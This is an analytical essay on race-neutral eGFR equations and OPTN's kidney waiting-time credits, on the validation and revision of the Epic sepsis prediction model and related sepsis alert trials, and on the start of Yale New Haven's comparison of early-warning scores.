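Before 2021, laboratories typically reported two eGFR values, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, as Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund explains in HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). With 18 and 20.9 side by side, a doctor could see the problem without the thousands of patient records that were needed to find the one with the cost label. But national guidelines recommended the race-based figure, so most doctors had little reason to choose the other one.

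Medical students were among the first to object to the multiplier, and they petitioned several teaching hospitals to drop it. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston did so in 2017. Nwamaka Eneanya and two other doctors argued against the race term in *JAMA* in 2019. These critics could persuade their own hospitals but had no authority over other hospitals.

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation, a patient organisation, and the American Society of Nephrology, which represents kidney specialists, set up a joint task force. Obayemi and colleagues report that 97 experts and patients were involved. Some thought that removing race would sacrifice accuracy to satisfy campaigners. Others thought it unscientific to sort patients into two racial groups without considering ancestry or social circumstances. In 2021 the task force recommended a new CKD-EPI equation without race.

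The task force was only partly external. Eneanya was a member, but so was Lesley Inker, who had worked on the earlier CKD-EPI equations and led the development of the new one. The task force could not compel laboratories to switch, but its recommendation was influential because of the two organisations behind it. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, for example, dropped the race-based calculation that November.

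The developers of the 2021 equation did more than delete the multiplier. They refitted the equation, which means they estimated all the coefficients again without using race. For men with a creatinine level above 0.9 mg/dL, it is:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^(age)

The new equation gives the 50-year-old man an estimate of 19.1, whatever his race. It lowers the estimate for Black patients and raises it somewhat for everyone else.

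The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating donated organs under federal law, was the first body that could compel hospitals to stop using the race term. Its board approved a ban on race-based eGFR calculations in June 2022, which took effect on 27 July. The ban covered only transplant decisions, so a family doctor's laboratory could keep using the old equation.

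The ban did little for people who had already lost waiting time. A hospital could move a candidate's start date back, but no earlier than the date the candidate joined the list, according to Transplant Living, a patient information site. Many Black patients had lost time before joining the list because the inflated eGFR had delayed their referral. When the board voted, two OPTN committees were already working on a proposal to restore that time, according to Healio (2022).

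OPTN's original proposal encouraged hospitals to take part, but the final policy required them to. The board passed it unanimously on 5 December 2022 (Healio, 2023), and it took effect on 5 January 2023. By 3 January 2024, every kidney transplant programme had to tell its candidates about the policy, search its list for those who qualified, apply to restore their lost waiting time and confirm in writing that it had finished.

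OPTN can inspect hospitals and demand records, but the government's power to enforce OPTN policies is limited. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, plans a regulation that would let the health secretary directly enforce certain OPTN policies "for the first time".

### Did Black patients receive more transplants?

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the main national evaluation of the restored waiting time in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. They used transplant records from January 2022 to June 2025 to study 181,314 adult kidney candidates, 56,344 of them Black. Hospitals obtained waiting-time credits for 21,119 candidates. The median credit was 1.7 years, with half between 0.9 and 3.0 years, and the credits totaled 51,061 years.

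The researchers used an interrupted time series. In this method, researchers measure the same rate at regular intervals before and after a policy change. They fit a line to the earlier measurements, extend it past the date of the change and check whether the later measurements depart from it. A standard version is:

rate in month t = a + b × t + c × P + d × (months since the change)

Here a is the starting rate and b is the trend before the change. P is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards, so c is the immediate jump and d is any change in the trend. A simple before-and-after comparison would include growth that was already under way in the policy's estimated effect. This method subtracts that growth, assuming it would have continued in a straight line.

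Among Black candidates, the jump was 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 7.0. Among all other candidates, the estimated change was small and not statistically significant, with an interval of −1.8 to 0.7. HCPLive and HealthDay (2026) both print that estimate as 0.6, but the interval centres on about −0.6, so both probably omit a minus sign.

Neither outlet states the time period for the 5.3 figure, but it is almost certainly a monthly rate. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, written for OPTN, counts 13,993 transplants to Black patients in the two years before the July 2022 ban. Black candidates spent 56,646 person-years on the list in that time, so the rate was 20.6 transplants a month per 1,000 candidates. In the next two years it was 25.4, an increase of 4.8. A yearly increase of 5.3 would be only about 2%, far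 too small to fit these numbers.

After the jump, the rate among Black candidates fell by 0.10 a month (interval 0.03 to 0.17), or 3.0 over the 30 months to June 2025, which is more than half of the original gain. The rate for other candidates fell just as quickly, so Black candidates kept their gain relative to them. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Garimella suggests that gains levelled off because the policy had made up for a historical disadvantage. That alone should have lowered only Black candidates' rates, so a common cause seems more likely.

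The study has important weaknesses. The trend line before the change rests on only 12 monthly measurements, and the ban on race-based equations took effect in the middle of them. The policy was also phased in. Hospitals had a year to complete the credits, and OPTN had counted 6,103 completed by July 2023. On a list of about 27,000 Black candidates, an immediate jump of 5.3 per 1,000 would mean roughly 140 extra transplants a month. Yet only 506 candidates with a credit received a kidney in the first six months, or about 84 a month, according to *New monitoring data shows kidney policies aimed at reducing health disparities* from UNOS, the non-profit that runs the network's operations under contract. Some of those 506 would have received one anyway. The gain probably built up over 2023, but the model places it all in January.

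For the same reason, the total number of transplants among credited candidates, 7,484 by June 2025, is not the number the policy caused.

Two of the researchers, co-author Eneanya and senior author Martha Pavlakis, had also taken a public position on the issue. Pavlakis had described the credits as a "restorative justice project" in the title of a 2023 article. This doesn't make the result wrong, but it helps that a different team reached a similar one. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, studied 166,099 candidates over the 14 months before and the 14 months after the policy. They compared Black and other candidates who had similar ages, diagnoses, insurance and time on dialysis. The rate of deceased-donor transplants rose significantly for Black candidates but not for the others.

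Lyden and colleagues found no apparent difference in deaths on the waiting list. Li's figures are similar. Deaths among Black candidates fell from 5.14 to 4.27 per 100 patient-years, but they also fell from 6.35 to 5.17 among White candidates and from 5.81 to 4.14 among Hispanic candidates. Obayemi and colleagues write that the credits "undoubtedly saved the lives" of Black patients, citing a five-year survival rate of only about 41% on haemodialysis. The inference is reasonable, since patients generally live longer with a transplant than on dialysis, but nobody has yet measured whether this policy saved lives.

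### Separating the new equation from the restored time

The new equation lets a Black patient qualify earlier in the course of the disease, while a credit moves someone already on the list closer to the front. OPTN introduced the ban on the old equation and the credits less than six months apart, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Li's report compares Black candidates in the two years before the ban with those in the two years after it. Hospitals were also submitting credits for about 19 months of the second period.

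| Black candidates and recipients | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| New candidates who joined the list before starting dialysis | 25.4% | 28.6% |
| New candidates who qualified by a laboratory value at registration | 34.8% | 46.1% |
| Share of all kidney transplants that went to Black patients | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Black recipients who had a transplant before starting dialysis | 11.5% | 15.0% |
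| Chance of a deceased-donor kidney within a year of joining the list (one-year groups) | 23.7% | 26.9% |

The new equation is the more likely explanation for the first row, because a credit can change a candidate's place on the list but not whether they were already on dialysis when they joined. The second row probably also reflects the new equation. The transplant figures could reflect either policy, or neither. Asian candidates' chance of getting a kidney within a year rose from 18.0% to 21.3%, about as much as Black candidates' chance did, although neither policy was meant to help Asian candidates.

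The sudden increase that Khazanchi and colleagues found is better evidence that the credits had an effect, because it is measured from January 2023, when the ban was already in force. But a patient who first qualified under the new equation in August 2022 might spend months having tests before joining the list, so some of the ban's effect may have appeared in 2023. Researchers could separate the two effects better by comparing hospitals that submitted their credits early in 2023 with those that waited until the deadline.

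### Why most Black candidates received no credit

Khazanchi told the Associated Press he was surprised that fewer than one in three Black candidates had received a credit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports that its researcher Jesse Schold found credits for 32% of Black candidates' listings in the first year. The totals in Khazanchi's study imply 37%, perhaps because they cover a longer period. These are shares of all Black candidates, not just eligible ones. Nobody knows how many were eligible, because eligibility depends on old medical records.

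Obayemi and colleagues studied the results at Northwestern, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. UNOS gave the hospital a list of 274 Black candidates, and 109 of them (40%) received a credit. The hospital could find no qualifying laboratory result for another 104. Of the rest, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and 9 had died. The paper describes all 274 as eligible, but UNOS selected them by race, so some of the 104 may never have had a qualifying result.

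The records are hard to find partly because the qualifying eGFR range is so narrow. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) requires proof that a candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or less without it. Under the 2009 equation, the result before the race multiplier must therefore fall between 17.3 and 20. A patient whose eGFR falls by 5 a year passes through that range in less than seven months. Someone who has one blood test a year could easily miss it, and someone who first learns of the disease when they need emergency dialysis has no earlier results. The credit therefore favours patients who already had regular care.

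Even when a result exists, it may be held by an emergency department, a family doctor or a commercial laboratory. Northwestern's staff searched the hospital's own electronic records by hand. Some other centres contacted patients' previous doctors or asked patients to look through their own papers. Obayemi and colleagues cite two other single-centre studies in which 26% and 54% of candidates received credits, and they suggest that different search methods may explain some of the gap. They also cite reports that some clinics erased old race-based results, which patients now need as evidence.

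OPTN responded with stricter rules, which took effect in September 2025. Each hospital must now document which sources it searches and what it finds, and tell every candidate whether they qualify. It also had to notify everyone who had joined its list since January 2024. Poff (2025), in a briefing paper also titled *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, reports that transplant hospitals were the only members to oppose the proposal, and that many objections concerned the work of notifying past candidates. OPTN kept that requirement but gave hospitals a year, until 11 September 2026, to meet it.

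It did not give hospitals a standard list of sources, because it considered this too prescriptive. I think that was a mistake. A hospital can comply by searching only its own records if its protocol says so, but patients with scattered records need a wider search.

Even with better searching, the credits would not help the many patients who died before 2023 or whose doctors never referred them for a transplant.

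### The objection about accuracy

The strongest scientific criticism of the new equation is that it may not be more accurate for Black patients. In 2021, Inker and colleagues tested both equations against measured GFR in about 4,000 people. The 2009 equation overestimated kidney function in Black participants by a median of 3.7, while the new one underestimated it by 3.6. For everyone else, the overestimate grew from 0.5 to 3.9 with the new equation. Deleting the multiplier from the 2009 equation without refitting it would have underestimated kidney function in Black participants by 7.1.

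Given these figures, calling the old equation wrong and the new one right is too simple. Shrestha and colleagues credit the 2021 equations with better accuracy, but that claim is easier to defend for the version that also uses cystatin C than for the one that uses creatinine alone.

Supporters reasonably reply that the two errors have different consequences. An overestimate can keep a patient from seeing a specialist or earning waiting time, while an underestimate usually leads to earlier referral to a specialist, who can order better tests. Shrestha and colleagues recommend adding cystatin C when the estimate could affect a clinical decision, such as when the result is close to 20. The median errors also come from people with a wide range of kidney function, so they may be smaller among patients near the threshold.

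Underestimates can do harm too, because they could lead a doctor to prescribe too low a dose of a drug or to reject a healthy person as a kidney donor. Shrestha and colleagues cite a prediction that the new equations will give more than 400,000 Black adults in the US a new diagnosis of kidney disease and move more than 500,000 to a more advanced stage. Many of them should get earlier treatment, but some will get a diagnosis they don't need.

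The new equation is now spreading to drug dosing. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations recommended it in place of the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which researchers developed using data from 249 White men. The organisations say the new equation more accurately predicts how fast the body clears a drug. This comparison with a much older equation does not settle whether the 2021 equation is more accurate than the 2009 one. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

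### The objection about scarce organs

There are not enough kidneys, so moving one candidate up the list moves others down. In Khazanchi's study, it is unlikely that all the extra kidneys for Black candidates came at other candidates' expense, but quite possible that some did. The sample had about 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate, so a complete transfer would have lowered the others' transplant rate by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The confidence interval for the change in their rate goes down only to −1.8. This evidence supports a weaker claim than that of L. Ebony Boulware, a doctor at Wake Forest University who was not involved in the study, whom The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes as saying that the findings suggest better care for Black patients "did not harm individuals of other races".

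A growing supply of organs probably reduced the effect. According to Li, total kidney transplants rose by 11% between the two periods. White patients received 845 more transplants than before, although their share fell from 42.6% to 40.0%. Even so, some patients would have received a kidney sooner without the credits.

Whether that is unfair depends on whether the old order was fair. If the equation wrongly kept a Black patient from earning two years of waiting time, any patient who moved ahead as a result benefited from the mistake, though they did nothing wrong. Restoring the two years gives both patients the places they should have had.

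This defence is strongest when the credit matches the delay the multiplier caused. The median credit of 1.7 years is close to the modelled delay of 1.9 years, so the typical credit looks about right. The largest credits are harder to justify. One was for 21.2 years, and the multiplier alone could have caused that delay only if the patient's kidney function had stayed almost level for two decades. OPTN backdates these patients' waiting time to the qualifying blood test, even if they joined the list much later. Other candidates who qualify by a blood test earn time only from the day they join. In effect, OPTN assumes that a Black patient with an accurate eGFR would have joined the list on the day of the test. That is sometimes too generous, but a hospital cannot reliably work out when a doctor would have referred someone many years ago.

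The credits could also face a legal challenge, because only candidates registered as Black or African American can receive them. The Federalist (2026), a conservative magazine, quotes a federal rule that took effect in July 2026 and says allocation decisions should follow medical criteria set through OPTN and "should not be made on the basis of race". The rule concerns a payment programme for transplant hospitals and does not cancel the credits. An opponent could still quote its language on race, and OPTN could answer that the credits are part of its own allocation rules and that each requires a laboratory result.

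## The Epic sepsis model before and after independent validation

The researchers who found that the Epic sepsis model performed poorly could not order hospitals to stop using it, unlike the national transplant network, which could order every hospital to stop using the race term. Four years after the researchers published their results, more than 100 health care organisations were still running the version they had tested.

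Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which each hour of delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in deaths. Doctors can confirm sepsis afterwards, but early sepsis looks like many other illnesses, so hospitals have good reason to want software that warns them.

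### How version 1 reached hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) puts Epic's share of the US inpatient market at 41.3%. In 2018 the company released the first version of a model that reads each patient's record every 15 minutes and gives a sepsis score from 0 to 100. Epic developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Healthcare IT News).

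Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input, such as heart rate or a laboratory result, by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

Here each x is an input and each b is a weight, which is the same for every hospital. The penalty applies only during development, when it shrinks the weights towards zero so that the model is less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data.

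Academic teams had already built many sepsis models, but few hospitals adopted them. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* describes how health record vendors got sepsis alerts into hospitals by building them into software that clinicians already used. Hospitals also had an incentive to use the alerts because federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates.

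### The 2021 Michigan validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The researchers worked for a customer of Epic and had not built the model, so this was external review.

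Independent validation found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the flagged stays involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case. The validation paper originally gave this number of patients as 15, which the journal corrected in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021).

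Doctors already knew about most of the sepsis cases that the model correctly flagged. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom it flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 alerts the model issued.

Healthcare IT News reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold, which produces fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. But at a higher threshold, the model would miss at least as many sepsis cases as before, and probably more. The AUROC would not change, because it covers all thresholds.

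Other teams found similar results. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of version 1, covering 11 sets of hospital data, and calculated an average AUROC of 0.65. Nine of the 11 sets came from a single hospital network and the other two from Michigan, so the average may not represent US hospitals in general. The range of AUROCs within that network, from 0.54 (barely better than chance) to 0.72, is more informative.

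The review also found lower pooled AUROCs than Epic reported for its models predicting readmission (0.70 against 0.73), the need for end-of-life care (0.76 against 0.89) and missed appointments (0.62 against 0.77). For Epic's general deterioration score, the two figures nearly matched.

### Suspected causes and the changes in version 2

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) later studied both versions in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They name three features of version 1 that may have contributed to its poor performance, though nobody has tested how much each one did. These are the use of antibiotics as an input, a non-clinical target label, and limited ability to work at new sites.

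An alert based on an antibiotic order may come after the doctor already suspects sepsis, but a reviewer who ignores the timing would still count it as a success.

The label had a related fault. Karandeep Singh, one of the 2021 researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary widely. Epic also defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and could not learn from the cases they missed. As with the care-management algorithm, checking the model against its own label would not expose the problem. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the company defined sepsis differently from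 his team.

Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that version 1 also worked less well at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. An early warning could be particularly useful at those hospitals.

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which consists of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient. The first tree makes a rough prediction. The second learns to predict the errors of the first, the third learns to predict the errors that remain, and so on:

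new prediction = previous prediction + step size × correction from the next tree

Unlike version 1, such a model can easily learn combinations, for instance that a fast pulse matters more when blood pressure is low. Hospitals can also fine-tune version 2 by retraining it on their own past records.

| Component | Version 1 (2018) | Version 2 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Penalised logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees |
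| Target label | Billed sepsis, with onset when a clinician intervened | Sepsis-3, a clinical definition |
| Adjustment to the hospital | Same weights everywhere | Optional retraining on local records |
| Antibiotics as an input | Yes | Unclear; the inputs include medicines given |

Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on an organ failure score. Researchers usually identify a suspected infection by a culture order and antibiotics in the patient's record. The new label is therefore closer to the illness itself, but it still leaves out patients whom no doctor suspected of having an infection.

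The last row of the table is hard to settle from outside Epic. Dutta and colleagues say that version 2's inputs include medicines given to the patient, but they do not specify which ones. They add that Epic makes the full details of the model's development available to its customers.

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model 17 months after the Michigan study, with a different label and the option of local training. Wong, Currey and colleagues describe it as addressing earlier methodological concerns, but they cite no statement from Epic about its reasons. In 2021 the company publicly defended version 1. The changes match the criticisms closely enough to make it plausible that the study prompted them, though Epic may have been planning a replacement anyway.

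### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had just replaced version 1. Version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 kept calculating scores that nobody saw, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

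Version 2 did better at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With each model's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the PPV was 13% to 26% for version 2 and 7% to 14% for version 1.

| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
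| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The last row depends on which patients the researchers excluded. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because the early scores are unstable. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, the model at this threshold caught 60% of the remaining cases, or 42% of all sepsis cases (0.60 × 0.699). Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that doctors needed no alert.

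Two features of the study may favour version 2. Its alerts were live and may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would make patients more likely to meet the definition of sepsis and the alerts more likely to count as correct. The rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. All four sites had also fine-tuned the model on their own records, so testing it on new patients at those sites was not a full external validation.

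In a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues report testing version 2 of the Epic sepsis model without local training at three hospitals near Boston, where the scores were hidden from clinicians. The AUROC was 0.86, so version 2's advantage probably does not depend entirely on local training.

Many of the patients in these studies were also easy to classify. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, again without showing anyone the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 overall, but 68% of the patients had gone home from the emergency department, and few of those had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The 2021 Michigan study covered only hospital stays, so comparing its 0.63 with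 version 2's 0.82 to 0.92 is misleading. The comparison of both versions on the same patients is fairer and still shows a clear improvement.

The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. At Mass General Brigham, the same scores had an AUROC of 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's sepsis quality measure.

Tuttle and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the usual method, which summarises each hospital stay by its highest score. Patients with sepsis typically stayed for almost a week and those without it for about five hours, so those without it had fewer chances to trigger a false alarm. When the researchers judged scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the PPV from 14.5% to about 4%. Using a similar method with a 12-hour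 window, Wong, Currey and colleagues found a smaller decline, to an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85. At their thresholds, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

Hospitals often respond to such numbers by silencing further alerts for several hours after the first. This reduces interruptions, but an early false alarm can then suppress a correct warning later the same day. With an eight-hour silence, the AUROC in Tuttle and colleagues' hourly analysis was 0.53, little better than chance.

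### Why a default threshold can mislead

Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and Emory needed one of 37. A version 2 score of 30 does not mean that the patient has a 30% chance of sepsis. The score's meaning also varies between hospitals, because they treat different patients and may have trained the model on different records.

According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a hospital's initial evaluation. At their own hospitals, that threshold caught 62% of sepsis cases. At Michigan it would catch fewer than 60%, because patients with sepsis who scored between 14 and 24 would no longer trigger an alert. At Emory it would catch more than 60%, but nurses would get more false alarms than at a threshold of 37. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity.

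A hospital that keeps the default alert threshold therefore does not know what share of its sepsis cases the model misses. Staff may notice a threshold that is too low because they see the extra alerts, but one that is too high is harder to notice because missed cases trigger no alert. To measure the share missed, the hospital has to run the model for a few months without showing staff the alerts, then compare its scores with the patients who turned out to have sepsis. It should repeat this whenever it retrains the model.

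### Hospitals that kept version 1

In May 2025 Epic reported that 125 organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. Wong, Currey and colleagues reported that by August version 2 had reached 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

The published results did not require any hospital to upgrade, and upgrading takes work. Mass General Brigham had to match each of the model's inputs to its own records and train the model on about 250,000 encounters. A hospital can skip the training, as the Tufts hospitals in Tuttle and colleagues' study did, but it still has to choose a threshold and check the results.

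Harris Health, the public health system in Houston, switched on version 1 on 4 December 2022, about a month after Epic released version 2 and 18 months after the Michigan study. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to Harris Health's two emergency departments during 2023, using Epic's recommended threshold of 6.

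Of 5,433 patients with sepsis, 550 (10%) had an alert in the six hours before it began. Ostermayer and colleagues report a higher sensitivity, 14.7%, because they counted another 1,703 patients with sepsis, whose alerts fell outside that window, as false alarms instead of missed cases. The positive predictive value was 7.6%. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

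If an alert at any point in the hospital stay counts as a success, the sensitivity rises to 41.5% and the PPV to 31.4%. These higher figures include alerts that came too late to serve as warnings.

### Evidence on survival

No published study has yet linked the move from version 1 to version 2 with better survival. Wong, Currey and colleagues state that they did not design their study to measure deaths. The Tufts and Mass General Brigham teams could not have measured an effect, because no clinician saw the scores. For *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to 31 May 2026 for studies of AI tools in live use and found four on sepsis, none of which tested version 2.

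One of the four is a randomised study from MetroHealth's emergency department, led by Yasir Tarabichi, who later co-wrote the four-system validation. For 285 patients with sepsis, the care team could see an early warning flag and the software automatically messaged a pharmacist. Another 313 patients with sepsis received standard care. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the intervention and 3.0 hours without it.

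The other main result was the number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28, a measure that combines survival with length of stay. The median was 24.1 days with the intervention and 22.5 without it. MetroHealth announced the study under the headline *MetroHealth Improves Sepsis Outcomes Using Epic AI* and credited the alert with higher survival and shorter stays. The combined result is encouraging, but it does not show that the alert saved lives. Hospital Healthcare Europe reports that neither the difference in hospital deaths (p = 0.086) nor the difference in length of stay (p = 0.124) was statistically significant on its own.

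The model was almost certainly version 1, although neither Taj and colleagues nor MetroHealth's announcement gives a version number. The announcement identifies the tool as Epic's. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an existing logistic regression model, which fits version 1 and not version 2. The study by Taj and colleagues appeared in print in March 2022, before version 2 existed, and MetroHealth used version 1 for its alerts until it adopted version 2.

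The Epic model performed poorly in several validations but apparently helped patients in the only randomised test of it among the four studies. Taj and colleagues rated that study at low risk of bias. However, it took place at one hospital and introduced the flag and the pharmacist together, so nobody can tell which made the difference. According to Kim and colleagues, the patients in the study had triggered the flag. If so, the results exclude patients the model missed, who would have gained nothing from the alert.

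Kim and colleagues combined 22 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency departments, including some manual alerts. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, mortality was 19% lower with an alert. The MetroHealth study was the only randomised trial among the 22. Most of the others compared patients before and after a hospital introduced an alert, so other improvements in sepsis care over the same period could explain part of the difference.

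### What the TREWS study compared

The best-known claim that a sepsis alert saves lives comes from a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues, which Taj and colleagues review in detail. It evaluated the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning alert that prompts a clinician to confirm or reject each warning. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had an adjusted risk of dying in hospital that was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

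Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study compared prompt responses with late or missing ones. Clinicians' reasons for responding promptly may themselves affect survival.

Suppose the system flags 1,000 patients with sepsis, and that prompt confirmation by clinicians has no effect on the risk of death. Half the patients have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of death, while the other half have a confusing mix of illnesses and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases but only 40% of the confusing ones.

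| Response | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Expected deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 400 | 200 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 13.3% |
| Late or none | 100 | 300 | 10 + 60 = 70 | 17.5% |

Prompt confirmation appears to cut deaths by 4.2 percentage points, although it had no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, but only for those in the records. Taj and colleagues point out that a prompt response may also depend on staffing and on how the illness is developing, and rate the study at serious risk of bias. The study could also understate the benefit if clinicians respond fastest to the patients closest to death. Earlier treatment may well have saved some of these patients, but the 3.3 points are not a reliable estimate of how many.

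### How a weak model can help and an accurate one can fail

The MetroHealth result is less surprising given that, after an alert, a doctor has to order antibiotics, a pharmacist has to prepare them and a nurse has to give them. A message to the pharmacist may speed up the preparation even when the doctor already suspects sepsis, so an alert that adds nothing to the diagnosis can still speed up treatment. PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* reports that Tarabichi told HealthLeaders that hospitals are more likely to improve sepsis outcomes by improving their existing processes, since the past decade had brought no major breakthroughs.

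In a trial in Thailand, a more accurate model than Epic's made little difference to how quickly patients received antibiotics. Taj and colleagues report that the machine-learning alert had an AUROC of 0.93 and appeared on a screen visible to the whole emergency department. Patients received antibiotics after a median of 46 minutes, compared with 50 minutes under the hospital's conventional alert. At MetroHealth, the less accurate Epic model was associated with a 42-minute reduction. The Thai hospital already treated sepsis quickly and had an alert in place, so its staff had little room to treat patients faster.

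However accurate a model is, its alerts can speed up treatment only if staff act on them. COMPOSER, a deep learning model used in two US emergency departments, had an AUROC of about 0.94 and sent its alerts to nurses. After it was introduced, sepsis mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical projection of the earlier trend. But patients received antibiotics sooner only when the nurse recorded that she would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses may have done this mainly for patients who were obviously ill, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one in the TREWS study.

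An accurate model can also fail because its alerts come too late. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC of version 2 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, a common first step when they suspect sepsis. Part of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from patients whom doctors were already investigating.

A trial to test directly whether version 2 saves lives would need about 13,500 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis mortality from 10% with version 1 to 9% with version 2. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 sepsis cases in just over a year, so it would need more than 15 years to run such a trial alone. The organisations that still use version 1 could probably run it together within a year or two, if they switched to version 2 in a random order and kept the rest of their sepsis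 care the same.

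## Yale New Haven's comparison of early-warning scores

Yale New Haven Health, a hospital group in Connecticut and Rhode Island, tested its warning tools on its own patients, whereas most hospitals that ran the Epic sepsis model had only other hospitals' research to judge it by. For years its staff had used the Epic Deterioration Index and the Rothman Index, two commercial scores that warn when a ward patient is getting worse for any reason. The group compared them with four alternatives and switched to one that did clearly better, though it is much less certain whether the switch saved lives.

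### Six scores on the same patients

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, examined 362,926 stays on ordinary wards at seven Yale hospital campuses between March 2019 and November 2023. In 16,693 of them (4.6%), the patient died on the ward or moved from there to intensive care. The researchers tested how well each score predicted either event in the next 24 hours.

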